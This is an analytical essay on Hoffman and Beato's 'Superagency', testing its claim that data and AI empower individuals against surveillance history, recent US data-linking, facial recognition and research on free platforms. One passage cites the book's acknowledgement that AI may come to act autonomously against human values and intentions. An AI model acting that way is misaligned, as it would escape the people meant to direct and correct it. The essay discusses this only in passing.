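# "Big Knowledge" versus Big Brother: Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato's case that data and AI empower individuals

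## The book and its argument

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* (2025), by Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, examines how artificial intelligence affects people's control over their own lives. Hoffman is an American technology investor who co-founded LinkedIn, the professional network, and was an early funder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Beato is a journalist who has covered technology and culture since the early days of the web. They argue that AI, together with the large collections of data it draws on, will mostly give individuals more knowledge and power to act.

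The second of the book's eleven chapters, "Big Knowledge", deals with the fear that whoever holds the data will watch and control people. Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's novel *1984*, has come to stand for that fear. Hoffman and Beato consider it a poor guide. They use "Big Knowledge" to mean what large collections of data become when individuals can use AI to learn from them. On the podcast Keen On America, Beato argued that technological progress has tended to strengthen individuals rather than central authorities, despite Orwellian predictions.

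Hoffman named two audiences in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman on AI 'Superagency'*, a podcast interview for the book's release. He wrote mainly for people who fear or doubt AI, hoping they would become curious enough to try it. He also wanted to reach the engineers and companies who build it. He told the host that worries about jobs, misinformation and privacy are all at root worries about agency, and that he would like builders to design with that in mind. If privacy matters only because people lose control without it, then a service that gives them enough control in return can make up for the lost privacy, but someone who values privacy for its own sake will not accept that trade, however useful the service.

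### Agency and superagency

The book's introduction, which also appeared separately as Hoffman's *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, defines agency as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Superagency is Hoffman's word for what happens when very many people can freely use a powerful technology, so that each gains from their own use and from everyone else's. The term refers to human agency and is unrelated to "AI agents", the industry's name for programs that carry out tasks on their own.

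Hoffman's favourite illustration is a doctor with a car. Someone who buys a car gains agency directly, because they can travel further and faster. If the local doctor buys one, patients gain too, because the doctor can make more house calls. In the version Hoffman told in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, a sick child or grandparent who cannot travel gets a visit at home. The benefits of cars therefore spread far beyond their owners, including to families without one. The AI counterpart is a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI's help. The patient may never touch the software but gets the better diagnosis. KQED's *In "SuperAgency," Reid Hoffman Argues AI Will Empower, not Diminish, Us* quotes a passage in which Hoffman and Beato compare the physical mobility that cars gave people with the "cognitive mobility" that AI gives them.

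The example works because the doctor wants what the patient wants. Other people's new powers are not always so welcome, and Hoffman conceded to Masters of Scale that gains in agency are "never only additive". The car took away carriage drivers' livelihoods, and the telephone exposed its owners to calls from anyone. AI also gives new powers to criminals, terrorists and rogue states, which worries him. A company or government that can learn a great deal about a person gains power too, and whether that person benefits depends on how it uses that power.

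Hoffman also gives the example of an Uber passenger. He counts giving up the steering wheel as a gain in agency, even though it looks like a loss, because the passenger chose the ride and gets home without having to own a car or stay sober. On this view, people can hand over a great deal and still be in control, provided they choose to. It is harder to judge how real that choice is when a person clicks "accept" on a data policy than when they take a ride.

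### The techno-humanist compass and the four camps

Hoffman and Beato want to judge each technology by whether it widens human agency, individual and collective. They call this test a "techno-humanist compass". They prefer a general direction to a fixed plan because nobody can foresee where AI will lead. In practice, they want billions of people to have access to AI and be able to experiment with it as they choose.

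Hoffman and Beato also argue against pauses and bans. They say that because groups, companies and countries compete, it is hard to reach an agreement to hold back a technology, and harder still when the technology is more powerful. Some people may want to slow down a technology that might one day replace them. Hoffman and Beato answer that people can protect their agency only by taking part in how AI develops, and that they should do so as fast as it is changing.

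The compass is a rule for preferring more agency to less, but it includes no way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. For example, a shop that tracks its customers may learn to serve most of them better and to overcharge a few, which would increase agency for some and reduce it for others.

The authors sort the people who argue about AI into four camps. Arango's review *Superagency* (2025) summarises them, and Hoffman has described them in several talks:

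- Doomers believe that superintelligent AI could, in the worst case, destroy humanity. In Hoffman's telling they want to do everything possible to stop it.
- Gloomers think AI is coming anyway and will do harm through job losses, disinformation and bias. They regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these nearer problems.
- Zoomers think the gains will far exceed the risks, and want to go as fast as possible.
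- Bloomers expect large gains too, but think people have to steer towards them and watch for risks on the way.

Hoffman is a bloomer, and he told Masters of Scale that he is not a zoomer because people handle new technologies badly and have to manage their arrival deliberately. His politics fit the label fairly well. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which pressed the leading laboratories to plan for security and test for dangers, and he urged caution about releasing the inner workings of powerful models for anyone to download. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer saw *Superagency* more harshly, as an attempt to persuade readers that regulating the industry is undemocratic and holds back progress.

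The scheme's inventors place themselves, a little flatteringly, between the frightened and the reckless. The scheme also has no natural place for someone who fears Big Brother. Such a person is closest to the gloomers, but is concerned with who holds the data and what they may do with it, and need not hold any view about how good AI will become. A zoomer could share that concern.

### The appeal to past alarms

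Hoffman and Beato draw much of their confidence from history. In the introduction they recall that fifteenth-century critics of the printing press expected it to spread heresy and misinformation and weaken the clergy. Critics of the telephone thought it would replace in-person visits and make friends too transparent to one another. Others said the car was destroying family life because single men were saving for a Model T instead of marrying, and married men were divorcing to escape the cost of keeping up. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported labour experts' warnings that automation would add to the "permanently unemployed", yet American unemployment was lower when the book came out than in 1961. Hoffman and Beato conclude that technologies that look dehumanising at first usually turn out to be the opposite.

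Some of those critics were right that the press spread heresy and weakened the clergy, and Hoffman himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed it. Hoffman and Beato's point must be that printing was worth it in the end. Most readers will agree, but that would have been little comfort to people who lived through the wars.

A list of technologies that turned out well does not show that AI will. The Kirkus Reviews critic accuses Hoffman and Beato of "hasty generalizations", a charge that fits this list. Printing, telephones and cars are on it because they lasted and few people would now give them up. Products that did lasting damage are missing. Hoffman mentioned two, cigarettes and opioids, in an interview with Goldman (2025), *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI*. He argued that the market can broadly decide which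 products people adopt, but allowed that these two are "more challenging".

A closer precedent for AI is social media, which also runs on personal data. In Amanpour and Company's *Reid Hoffman on What Could Possibly Go Right With Our AI Future* (2025), the writer Walter Isaacson suggested to Hoffman that social media seems to have made it harder for people to control their lives. Hoffman did not dispute this, and instead described a future AI assistant that would act for the user by checking doubtful claims and warning of fraud. Such an assistant would be useful, but Hoffman was predicting what AI might do rather than defending social media.

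The history supports a more modest conclusion. If alarm greets nearly every new technology, good or bad, then alarm about AI is only weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. Hoffman and Beato come close to saying this when they write that the future is hard to foresee "for pessimists and optimists alike".

They also give the best reason to think that AI may break the pattern. They acknowledge in the introduction that AI can already imitate core aspects of human intelligence, and that many researchers expect it to become able to act with complete autonomy, in ways that do not match human values or intentions. Hoffman similarly conceded in Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI* that AI particularly frightens people because "it's an agent", and he expects it to change society faster than anything before it.

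The doctor's car goes where the doctor steers it, but an AI system may recommend or even decide which patients the doctor should see, and may do so from data that neither doctor nor patient has looked at. A reviewer for the trade publication People Matters asks whether systems that predict and even preempt people's choices can really enhance their agency, or whether readers are "mistaking convenience for empowerment". Hoffman and Beato cannot answer that by pointing to past technologies, because none of them made choices for their users to anything like this degree, so they need a separate argument that people will stay in charge.

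### Hoffman's interests

Hoffman stands to gain if people trust AI companies with their data, and he lists most of his connections in the introduction. He co-founded LinkedIn, which relies on what its members disclose about their careers. He sold it to Microsoft in 2016 for $26.2 billion, according to Reuters (2026), and joined Microsoft's board the following year. He was one of OpenAI's first donors when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, led the first investment in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from 2019 to early 2023. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. He has invested in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock, where he was a partner when the book appeared.

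Goldman adds that, as of January 2025, Hoffman's charitable foundation owned shares in OpenAI's for-profit arm, with any gains going to his philanthropy. Goldman also reports that Inflection had by then dropped its plan to train its own large models, and that the staff who wanted to continue that work had gone to Microsoft. On 27 January 2025, the day before the book came out, Hoffman launched Manas AI, a company that uses AI to look for cancer drugs.

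Hoffman decided on 2 June 2026 not to stand for re-election to Microsoft's board, according to a regulatory filing (Microsoft, 2026). He will remain a director until the annual meeting on 8 December 2026 (Constantin, *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*, 2026). He is leaving to spend more time on Manas, another of his AI interests (Bloomberg, *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft's Board*, 2026). An undated biography lists him as a partner at Greylock and co-founder of Manas (Starling, *Reid Hoffman*). It is less clear whether his foundation has kept its OpenAI shares since January 2025 and whether he still has a stake in Inflection.

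Hoffman anticipates the charge of bias. He writes in the introduction that some readers will think his optimism is hype, his idealism is a way to earn a return, and his positions give him a standing incentive to oversell the benefits of AI and play down its dangers. The Kirkus Reviews critic comes close to this charge by calling the book's proposals "industry-friendly ideas". Hoffman replies that he invests in AI because he believes it can do people a great deal of good, not the other way round, and that seeing the progress at first hand has strengthened that belief. He adds that because he wants the technology to succeed, he has every reason to stay alert to its dangers.

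This is a fair answer to the accusation of bad faith, but a weaker answer to the concern about honest bias. Hoffman grants that the "positive outcomes" of his own career have shaped his outlook. He has spent that career among successful technology companies, so his experience comes from much the same sample as the book's list of inventions. Beato, who has no comparable record as an investor, told Keen On America of a tension between Hoffman's entrepreneurial optimism and his own more measured outlook, which came out when they discussed whether the big technology companies deserve trust. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to test it on evidence from people with less at stake.

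### The argument in four premises

Hoffman and Beato argue largely through stories and comparisons, which makes their case pleasant to read and rather hard to test. The four premises below are a reconstruction, not in their own words, of the part about data and surveillance.

1. The surveillance state that people have feared since the 1960s did not arrive, and computing empowered individuals instead. The authors contrast the congressional hearings of that decade, on what mainframe computers might do to privacy and free will, with a present in which personal computers and smartphones have brought "individualism and self-determination".

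2. People who share more data get more back. The authors have in mind above all what they call the private commons: privately owned online services that work like public infrastructure and that people use in exchange for data or attention.

3. AI lets individuals themselves learn from that data while they stay in charge. The authors' model is an "informational GPS". A satellite navigation system suggests a route, and the driver remains free to ignore it.

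4. Harms can be corrected as they appear. This is the idea behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a technology to the public early and correcting it as problems appear.

Hoffman and Beato conclude that data and AI mainly increase individual agency. Their claim allows for the losses that Hoffman admits, so a few abuses would not refute it. A critic would have to show that the losses are large or lasting, or that they fall on people who get little in return.

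## Did the feared surveillance state fail to arrive?

The mid-1960s congressional hearings that Hoffman and Beato recall were largely about social scientists' proposal for a National Data Center, which would have used computers to combine the statistics collected by US government agencies. The government never built it. Hoffman and Beato treat the fears of that time as a false alarm, so it matters what people feared and why the plan failed.

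### The National Data Center

*Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the centre to economists who wanted better access to data, though people often remember it as President Lyndon Johnson's idea. In April 1965 a committee under Richard Ruggles of Yale reported that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes. The public had paid for all of it, yet researchers struggled to find out what existed. New programmes on poverty, housing and education were raising questions that only such data could answer.

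The Ruggles committee wanted a centre that would preserve the tapes and give researchers aggregate results without revealing whose records they came from. Edgar Dunn, a consultant the Bureau of the Budget hired to review the plan, thought linking records was a bigger problem than storing them. The agencies had organised their files so differently that nobody could connect them, and he called "record association" the "paramount need". A task force under the economist Carl Kaysen backed the centre in October 1966 and proposed uniform rules to keep the data confidential.

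Linking agencies' files made the plan both useful and alarming. To link files from two agencies, somebody has to establish that they concern the same person, and a computer that can do this for a statistician can also do it for the police.

When a House subcommittee examined the plan for a statistical centre in July 1966, the plan's supporters could not explain how the centre would differ from one that compiled dossiers on individuals. Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, accepted that they did not intend to compile dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by". Vance Packard, who had written a popular book on the loss of privacy, told the subcommittee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than a seeker of power.

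The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* ran the headline "Computer as Big Brother", and *The New York Times* foresaw an "Orwellian nightmare". *The Wall Street Journal* argued more carefully that few officials would try to abuse the centre, but that federal agencies had already harassed individuals and businesses. It said a free people should rely on laws, not on officials' good intentions. A Senate survey then found that federal agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals. Much of the information was irrelevant to the agencies' work, and some agencies did not enforce their own confidentiality rules.

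In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the centre until its designers had worked out how to protect privacy. Holt writes in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that the discussion was over by 1970. She also reports that Paul Baran, an engineer whose work helped to shape the internet, warned Congress that connecting many separate computer systems could endanger privacy. If he was right, stopping one big centre would not be enough to protect it.

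### Hoffman and Beato's reading

*What Could Possibly Go Right?*, an excerpt from Hoffman and Beato's book, contrasts the individualism of the smartphone age with the "crushing authoritarian compliance" that people once feared. The book's "Big Knowledge" chapter returns to Packard. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, both hostile critics of the AI industry, read parts of the chapter aloud on their podcast (*The Anti-Bookclub Tackles 'Superagency'*, 2025). In those passages, Hoffman and Beato imagine Packard's unease at LinkedIn, which is "not just a national data center, but a global one". They add that in the 1960s, too, people had volunteered much of the data that government and business held. They write that the right to be left alone is "not always the most productive right to organize your life around".

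LinkedIn is rather like what Packard dreaded, and people use it to find jobs. Bender objects that this comparison blurs the difference between government surveillance, which nobody can opt out of, and a service that people choose. She is right that the difference matters here, because LinkedIn members decide what to put on their pages and can close their accounts, whereas the law requires Americans to answer the census and file tax returns. LinkedIn's success is evidence that people will disclose a good deal when it helps them, but it is poor evidence of what a government would do with records it can demand.

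Hoffman also makes a cultural argument in *Don't be afraid! Artificial Intelligence will empower humanity*, an essay first published in *The New York Times*. He complains that sceptics call everything from video recommendations to navigation apps "Orwellian". In Orwell's novel, he writes, screens let a totalitarian regime rule a powerless people. Today, he argues, plumbers and presidents alike want to be influencers, and cultural power is flowing to independent figures such as the podcaster Joe Rogan, the YouTube star MrBeast and the campaigner Malala Yousafzai.

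Nobody in Orwell's Oceania could have had Rogan's career, and a government that cannot decide who gets an audience has lost a power the Party depended on. But this argument is about who can speak, and people fear Big Brother mainly because he watches them. Gaining a large audience may make a person easier to watch.

Peter Huber made a similar case much earlier in *Orwell's Revenge* (1994), which concentrates on the telescreen, the two-way television through which the Party watches people in their homes. According to Kirkus Reviews, Huber considered *1984* the most important book since the war but thought Orwell "completely, irredeemably, outrageously wrong" about what such technology would do. Huber argued that combining communications with computing naturally tends to create markets in information, and so works against the Party's kind of control. He was writing just after the Cold War,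 when recent events seemed to support him. Hoffman and Beato have thirty more years of history to draw on, including the arrival of the smartphone and evidence that markets in information can also supply governments with data.

### What the alarm achieved

If a warning leads people to prevent the danger, it has succeeded, but it will look exaggerated afterwards. Gallagher and Packard predicted a national system of dossiers and campaigned against what they took to be the first step towards one, and the government dropped it. Shoshana Zuboff gave a similar account of Orwell in *Time* on the seventieth anniversary of *1984*. In her view, he wrote the novel to alert Britain and America to a danger that had survived the defeat of the Nazis.

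Kraus links the Privacy Act of 1974 to the outcry over the data centre and to anger about wiretaps and psychological testing. The Act lets people see and correct the records that federal agencies keep on them. It also forbids agencies to pass those records on without consent, with some exceptions. One exception covers any "routine use" that an agency has announced in advance and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the data.

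A history that moves straight from the hearings to the personal computer leaves out evidence that people at the time had reason to fear surveillance. Holt recounts that a Senate committee under Frank Church found in 1975 that federal agencies had spied extensively on Americans, often for their political beliefs and with no link to violence or foreign threats. Journalists had also exposed a computerised domestic spying operation under Presidents Johnson and Nixon that connected intelligence agencies with more than twenty universities. Gallagher had personal reasons for concern, since by Holt's account J. Edgar Hoover's FBI had persecuted him for years.

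Hoffman and Beato's strongest available reply is that the alarm achieved rather little. The historian Margaret O'Mara, whom Holt quotes, points out that the laws of the 1970s let people find out what federal databases contained but did not address whether agencies should have gathered the information at all. The laws also left private companies largely alone, and these became the main keepers of Americans' data. If the safeguards were so weak and the data accumulated anyway, something else must have kept the United States free. The example of the Nordic countries supports this reply. They give every resident an identity number and link official records for research, much as Dunn wanted, and they are among the freest societies in the world.

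This answer is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a data centre would have led straight to tyranny, but it gives less reason to think the alarm was a mistake. America presumably stayed free because of its courts, elections and press, and the hearings and editorials of 1966 were examples of those institutions working. The episode also fits poorly with the book's case for iterative deployment, because Congress objected before anyone had built the centre.

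### Empowered and watched

A smartphone supports both individualism and surveillance, though Hoffman and Beato write as if more of one meant less of the other. When it shows its owner the way home, it also creates a record of where she has been, which a company may keep and an investigator may later obtain. The Intercept (2016) describes the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that Orwell failed to foresee the role pleasure would play in surveillance. Orwell's Party tries to stamp out desire, while modern surveillance relies on what people enjoy doing. *Dystopian By Default*, from 1984 Today!, summarises the security expert Bruce Schneier's stronger view that corporate data collection and state surveillance have fused into a single system.

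The AI assistant that Hoffman hopes for would make the problem worse. He imagines it remembering all of a person's payments, appointments and "likes", so that it could explain years later how she made a decision. He also accepts that third parties may obtain such data and use it to predict and influence what people do. A full record of someone's spending, movements and opinions is roughly what Gallagher's generation meant by a dossier. This one would help its subject far more than a government file would, but it would be just as useful to anyone else who could read it.

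A defender of the book can reply that a state can hold information about people without controlling them. Citizens who can publish, organise and film the police are harder to bully, so a state may have less power over them even as it learns more about them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The press reported this freely and Congress ended the programme in 2015, which offers some support for the defender's view. But the episode also shows that a democracy can watch its citizens for a long time without their knowledge, and it took a leak of secret documents to end the programme.

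AI weakens this reply, because until recently the labour that surveillance required did much to limit it. openDemocracy describes how Britain employed large numbers of women during the Second World War to monitor telephone calls, letters and telegrams. Their biggest problem was volume. They could not pick out key phrases automatically, so they had to report everything and leave others to decide what mattered. Orwell's Big Brother also relied on large numbers of clerks to do the monitoring.

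Hoffman and Beato recognize that individuals can't read more than a sliver of what the world produces, and they want AI to do the reading. They write that if you follow a few well-known commentators, you are still "living in your own personal dark ages". But an AI that can do this reading for a job-seeker can also do it for a police force. For most of the history of computing, governments could collect far more than they could examine, so that history is a weak guide to surveillance with AI.

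### Other governments

The passage about individualism and self-determination refers to "the average U.S. citizen". China is the obvious contrast. In *Is there life after ‘big data’?*, Ivakhiv (2022) commented on a *New York Times* investigation of surveillance there and reduced the familiar fear to an equation in which big data plus authoritarian government equals "techno-totalitarianism". China also has hundreds of millions of smartphone users and a huge influencer industry, so those things cannot be what kept the United States from going the same way.

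Hoffman and Beato could answer that the Chinese state is at fault, not its computers, and that advanced technology does not have to produce tyranny. *What Orwell's '1984' Reveals About the Threat of AI*, from Miller's Book Review, makes the related point that tyranny does not need advanced technology. In the novel, a lawless one-party state destroys privacy and truth with two-way televisions, posters and 1940s office equipment.

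That seems right, but if politics decides whether computing frees people or controls them, the American record is evidence about American law and government more than about computers. It will remain reassuring only while the legal and political limits hold, and even well-run governments find such limits inconvenient. The New Atlantis' *Digital Appeasement* mentions that Singapore used its Covid-19 tracing app for law enforcement after promising the public that it would not.

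### Linking the files since 2025

On 20 March 2025, less than two months after *Superagency* came out, President Trump signed an executive order called "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agencies to give designated federal officials prompt access to all unclassified records, and to share and combine those records. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The podcast Just Asking Questions discussed the order and a contract between Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

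The order's stated aim of finding waste and fraud is reasonable, and governments do lose money because agencies cannot compare their files. But to find the people who commit fraud, officials have to be able to act on individual files. Under the 1965 plan, by contrast, Ruggles and Dunn wanted to link records for research and promised that no individual would be identifiable in the results.

Lawsuits have since tested the 1970s laws, with mixed results. Trade unions and a retirees' group sued to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, out of Social Security records, which include people's earnings, bank details and medical information. In April 2025 a federal judge in Maryland restricted the team's access, finding that this access probably broke the Privacy Act. On 6 June the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions while the case continued.

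Tax records had stronger protection because Congress had tightened the rules on them in 1976, after the Nixon White House tried to use tax files against its enemies. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) nevertheless agreed to help ICE locate immigrants, and that summer it gave ICE about 47,000 taxpayers' addresses. In November a federal judge in Washington ruled that the IRS had broken the confidentiality law and halted the arrangement, at least for a time, but ICE already had the addresses.

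ICE's use of facial recognition shows what AI adds to surveillance. Its officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government databases for a matching face. Customs and Border Protection officers can use it too. According to an internal Homeland Security document that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government may keep the photographs for fifteen years, including those of US citizens. Illinois and Chicago challenged the practice in court in January 2026, as part of a wider suit over immigration enforcement.

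Hoffman's *Don't fear AI* (2024), printed in *The Times* of London, observed that facial recognition on every camera would almost end crime but would also "minimise privacy and liberty". Mobile Fortify is far more limited because an officer still has to choose whom to scan, but the person being scanned cannot choose, even if she owns a smartphone.

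## Who gains when people share their data with companies?

Hoffman and Beato's second premise is that people who share more data get more back. LinkedIn is a better test of this than any government database because joining is voluntary. In his *New York Times* essay of January 2025, Hoffman writes that more than two decades after co-founding the network, he still gets a steady stream of messages from members who found jobs, started businesses or changed careers through it. These members had made their experience and skills public, which people used to consider unwise.

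A public LinkedIn profile lets an employer find someone who was not looking for a job, and lying on it is risky because former colleagues can see it. Each new profile gives recruiters another reason to visit, so members also benefit from what others share. Hoffman's evidence is selective, though, because people who found work through LinkedIn may write to thank its founder, while those who got nothing from it have little reason to.

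Hoffman and Beato count LinkedIn as part of the private commons. In *Superagency*, they compare the services in this commons to Wikipedia because volunteers supply much of what makes them useful. They think users often get more value than they give. Navigation apps, perhaps the clearest example, use the speed of drivers' phones to locate traffic jams, which saves time for other drivers too.

The comparison with Wikipedia makes the companies look better than they are. A charity runs Wikipedia, and anyone may copy its articles and start a rival. A LinkedIn member can take her CV elsewhere, but she can't take the recruiters and colleagues who make the site worth using. If LinkedIn's owner changes the terms, she can accept them or leave.

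### An AI with a perfect memory

Hoffman's essay *A.I. Will Empower Humanity* opens with a game in which people ask ChatGPT to draw their lives based on everything they have told it. Hoffman says it often draws someone at a computer in a home office, perhaps with a guitar or a cat, but there may also be a large head of broccoli on the desk. The user then wonders whether she really talks about vegetables that much. Hoffman likes these pictures because they can show people a pattern in their lives that they had missed.

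The personal AI he hopes for would look for such patterns across all of a user's digital records, including her messages, and could find more of them the more she shared. Someone thinking of moving to another city could ask it how her feelings about home had changed. It might point to her irritated posts about traffic, or to how often she now clicked on jobs a hundred kilometres away.

The third premise is that people stay in charge while they learn from the data. In the lecture that *The Times* printed in December 2024, Hoffman extended his comparison with satellite navigation. When a driver ignores a navigation app's advice, the app finds a new route to the destination she chose, and a ChatGPT user can likewise redirect the chatbot with a new instruction.

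The comparison with GPS works best where people can tell good advice from bad. A driver soon finds out whether the directions were right. Someone who moves house because an AI told her she was unhappy where she lived has no such check, especially if the AI also chose which of her old messages to show her, so although she is free to ignore its advice, she may not know when she should.

GPS itself also differs from the personal AI in that people gain knowledge from it without giving up any data. A GPS receiver works out its position from the satellites' signals and sends nothing back to them. The driver reveals her location only when an app reports it to a company, for instance to measure traffic.

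### A warning about a book

Hoffman also imagines an AI that studies someone's reading and warns her before she buys a book with "only a 10 percent chance you'll get past Page 6". The novelist Sam Buntz quotes the line in the Washington Examiner's *Beware the tech overlord's promise of 'enlightenment' through AI* (2025) and finds the idea much less appealing than Hoffman does.

To give that warning, the AI would need a record of the books she had started and where she stopped, which an e-reader could supply. Her own history might cover only a few hundred books, so the AI would also need data on how far similar readers got in this one. The 10 percent figure would be accurate only if readers got past page six in about a tenth of such cases.

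Other people could use the same record. A bookseller might use it to recommend books she would finish. But shops earn as much from unread books as from read ones, so it might instead work out how big a discount would persuade her to buy a book she was unsure about. Her reading might also reveal that she was ill, in debt or thinking of divorce, which could interest a lender, an employer or a political campaign.

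Much of this risk would go away if the record stayed on her own device. A developer could train a model on other readers' histories, and she could download it and run it on her own. She would get the same warning, and the bookseller would learn nothing beyond what she had bought there. Anyone who got into her device could still read the record, and other readers would have had to share some data, though perhaps only in a form that did not identify them.

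This arrangement would give Hoffman most of what he wants from a personal AI. People can learn from their own data without giving it to a company, so his third premise doesn't depend on his second, which assumes they will share it. Hoffman and Beato's case for individual knowledge is therefore stronger than their case for sharing data with companies.

Buntz would still object if people kept their data at home, because he argues that an AI captures only the "apparent self" people present online and misses the private one. He thinks Hoffman treats a person as already fully known, with no reason to read something new or to consult her imagination or conscience.

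Buntz overstates this, since Hoffman wants the AI to advise people and leave the choice to them. But the book example supports Buntz better than his own remarks about the soul do. If the reader follows the warning, she never finds out whether it was wrong, and the AI gets no evidence that it was. She would have kept reading about two out of twenty such books, and one of those might have changed her taste. Past behaviour can also mislead an AI about what a person wants, since someone who scrolls through videos until two in the morning may wish she didn't.

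### Behavioural surplus

Shoshana Zuboff, a longtime professor at Harvard Business School, is more concerned with what companies do with data once they have it. Her paper *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* uses Google as an example. At first the company treated its records of people's searches as waste. Then its engineers learned to use them to improve the search engine, so users got back whatever value they created in the form of better results.

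After the dot-com crash, investors pressed Google for revenue, and it began to use the same records to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls data beyond what a service needs "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to predict what people will do, and they sell the predictions to advertisers, their real customers. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

Her account helps show where the second premise holds. When people's data improve the service, those who share more may well get more back. Once the service has the data it needs, sharing more may mainly benefit advertisers. A LinkedIn member knows what she wrote on her profile, but probably not what the company could infer from the job adverts she opens.

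Zuboff's complaint is also about agency, the value that Hoffman puts first. She argues that privacy has shifted from people to companies more than it has eroded, because companies have taken over people's right to decide what to disclose. She quotes Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who predicted in 2001 that "everything you've ever heard or seen or experienced will become searchable". Page was describing Google's business, but his prediction closely resembles Hoffman's idea of a personal AI.

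In *Economies of Surveillance*, which reviews Zuboff's book for the *Harvard Law Review*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq praise her detailed accounts of harm to privacy and fairness. But they find her prone to "unwarranted hyperbole" and think she neglects the benefits people get from these services. They have a point, because advertising pays for search engines that people use for free. A fair test of the bargain would compare today's service with one that collected less data and earned less from it, because almost any amount of collection looks worthwhile when the alternative is no service at all.

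In response to the worry about manipulation, Hoffman suggests that an AI could study someone's browsing and warn her when advertising algorithms were influencing what she bought, or when a social media feed was leading her towards increasingly extreme posts. This seems feasible, since an AI with her browsing history could notice that ads for the same shoes had appeared on site after site for a week. But a company that makes its money from advertising has little reason to build such a tool, and the tool would need the same data that advertisers want. It would be easier to trust if she paid for it and it ran on her own device.

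For now, most people use chatbots that run on a company's computers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include health information and uploaded files, and four of the six appeared to include children's chats. The study covered only what the policies allowed, so it could not establish what each company did in practice.

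Chats used to train a chatbot are not behavioural surplus in Zuboff's sense if they only improve the chatbot. This is closer to how Google first used search data, and users get a better product. But Hoffman's case depends on people choosing to share, and sharing by default includes everyone who never thought about it.

### What free services are worth

Economists have tried to measure what people get from services they do not pay for. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked a representative sample of American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a sum ranging from $1 to $1,000. To make people answer honestly, the researchers acted on one in every 200 choices, and paid anyone who gave up Facebook only after checking that they had stayed off the site.

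The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show a real fall. In a laboratory version with students in Europe, the median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for maps on a phone and €1.52 for LinkedIn. The low figure for LinkedIn, Hoffman's favourite example, is awkward for his argument, but students are not its typical users, and a median would miss a service that is worth a great deal to a few people who are changing jobs.

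In larger surveys of American internet users, the median person valued a year's access to search engines at $17,530 and to social media at $322. These figures are less reliable because no money changed hands, but they still suggest that people benefit greatly from free services, as Hoffman and Beato believe.

But each person was imagining life without a service that everybody else still had. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) separated the value of using a platform from the loss from being the one who leaves. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to value TikTok or Instagram in three ways, again with real money at stake. The table gives the average value that users placed on four weeks' access.

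| What would happen | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| The student leaves after the other participants on campus have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| All participants on campus leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have everyone, including herself, leave the platform. About the platform's existence, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users reported a negative value. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it not exist.

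Both sets of results can be right. Suppose *u*(1, *X*) is what someone gets from using a free platform when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) is what she gets from staying off. The usual measure of her benefit is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*). But her gain from the platform's existence is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), where *u*(0, 0) is her position if nobody used it, which the researchers set at zero. The two measures agree only if being left out does not make her worse off.

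Staying off TikTok while others use it seems to leave the average user $79 worse off than she would be in a world without it, because using it leaves her $24 worse off and leaving alone would add another $55. The usual method counts her wish to avoid that loss as a benefit of TikTok. The students in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' laboratory said they valued WhatsApp at €536 partly because losing it could cut them off from friends and family. WhatsApp may still be good for them, but their valuation doesn't show that it is.

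There are also reasons for caution about the second study. The researchers said they would run the campus-wide shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants thought there was about a 45 percent chance of this happening for Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language summary, reports that only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app when asked directly, compared with 60 percent in the experiment. The share who said this when asked directly was higher for Instagram, at 57 percent. College students may also differ from older users.

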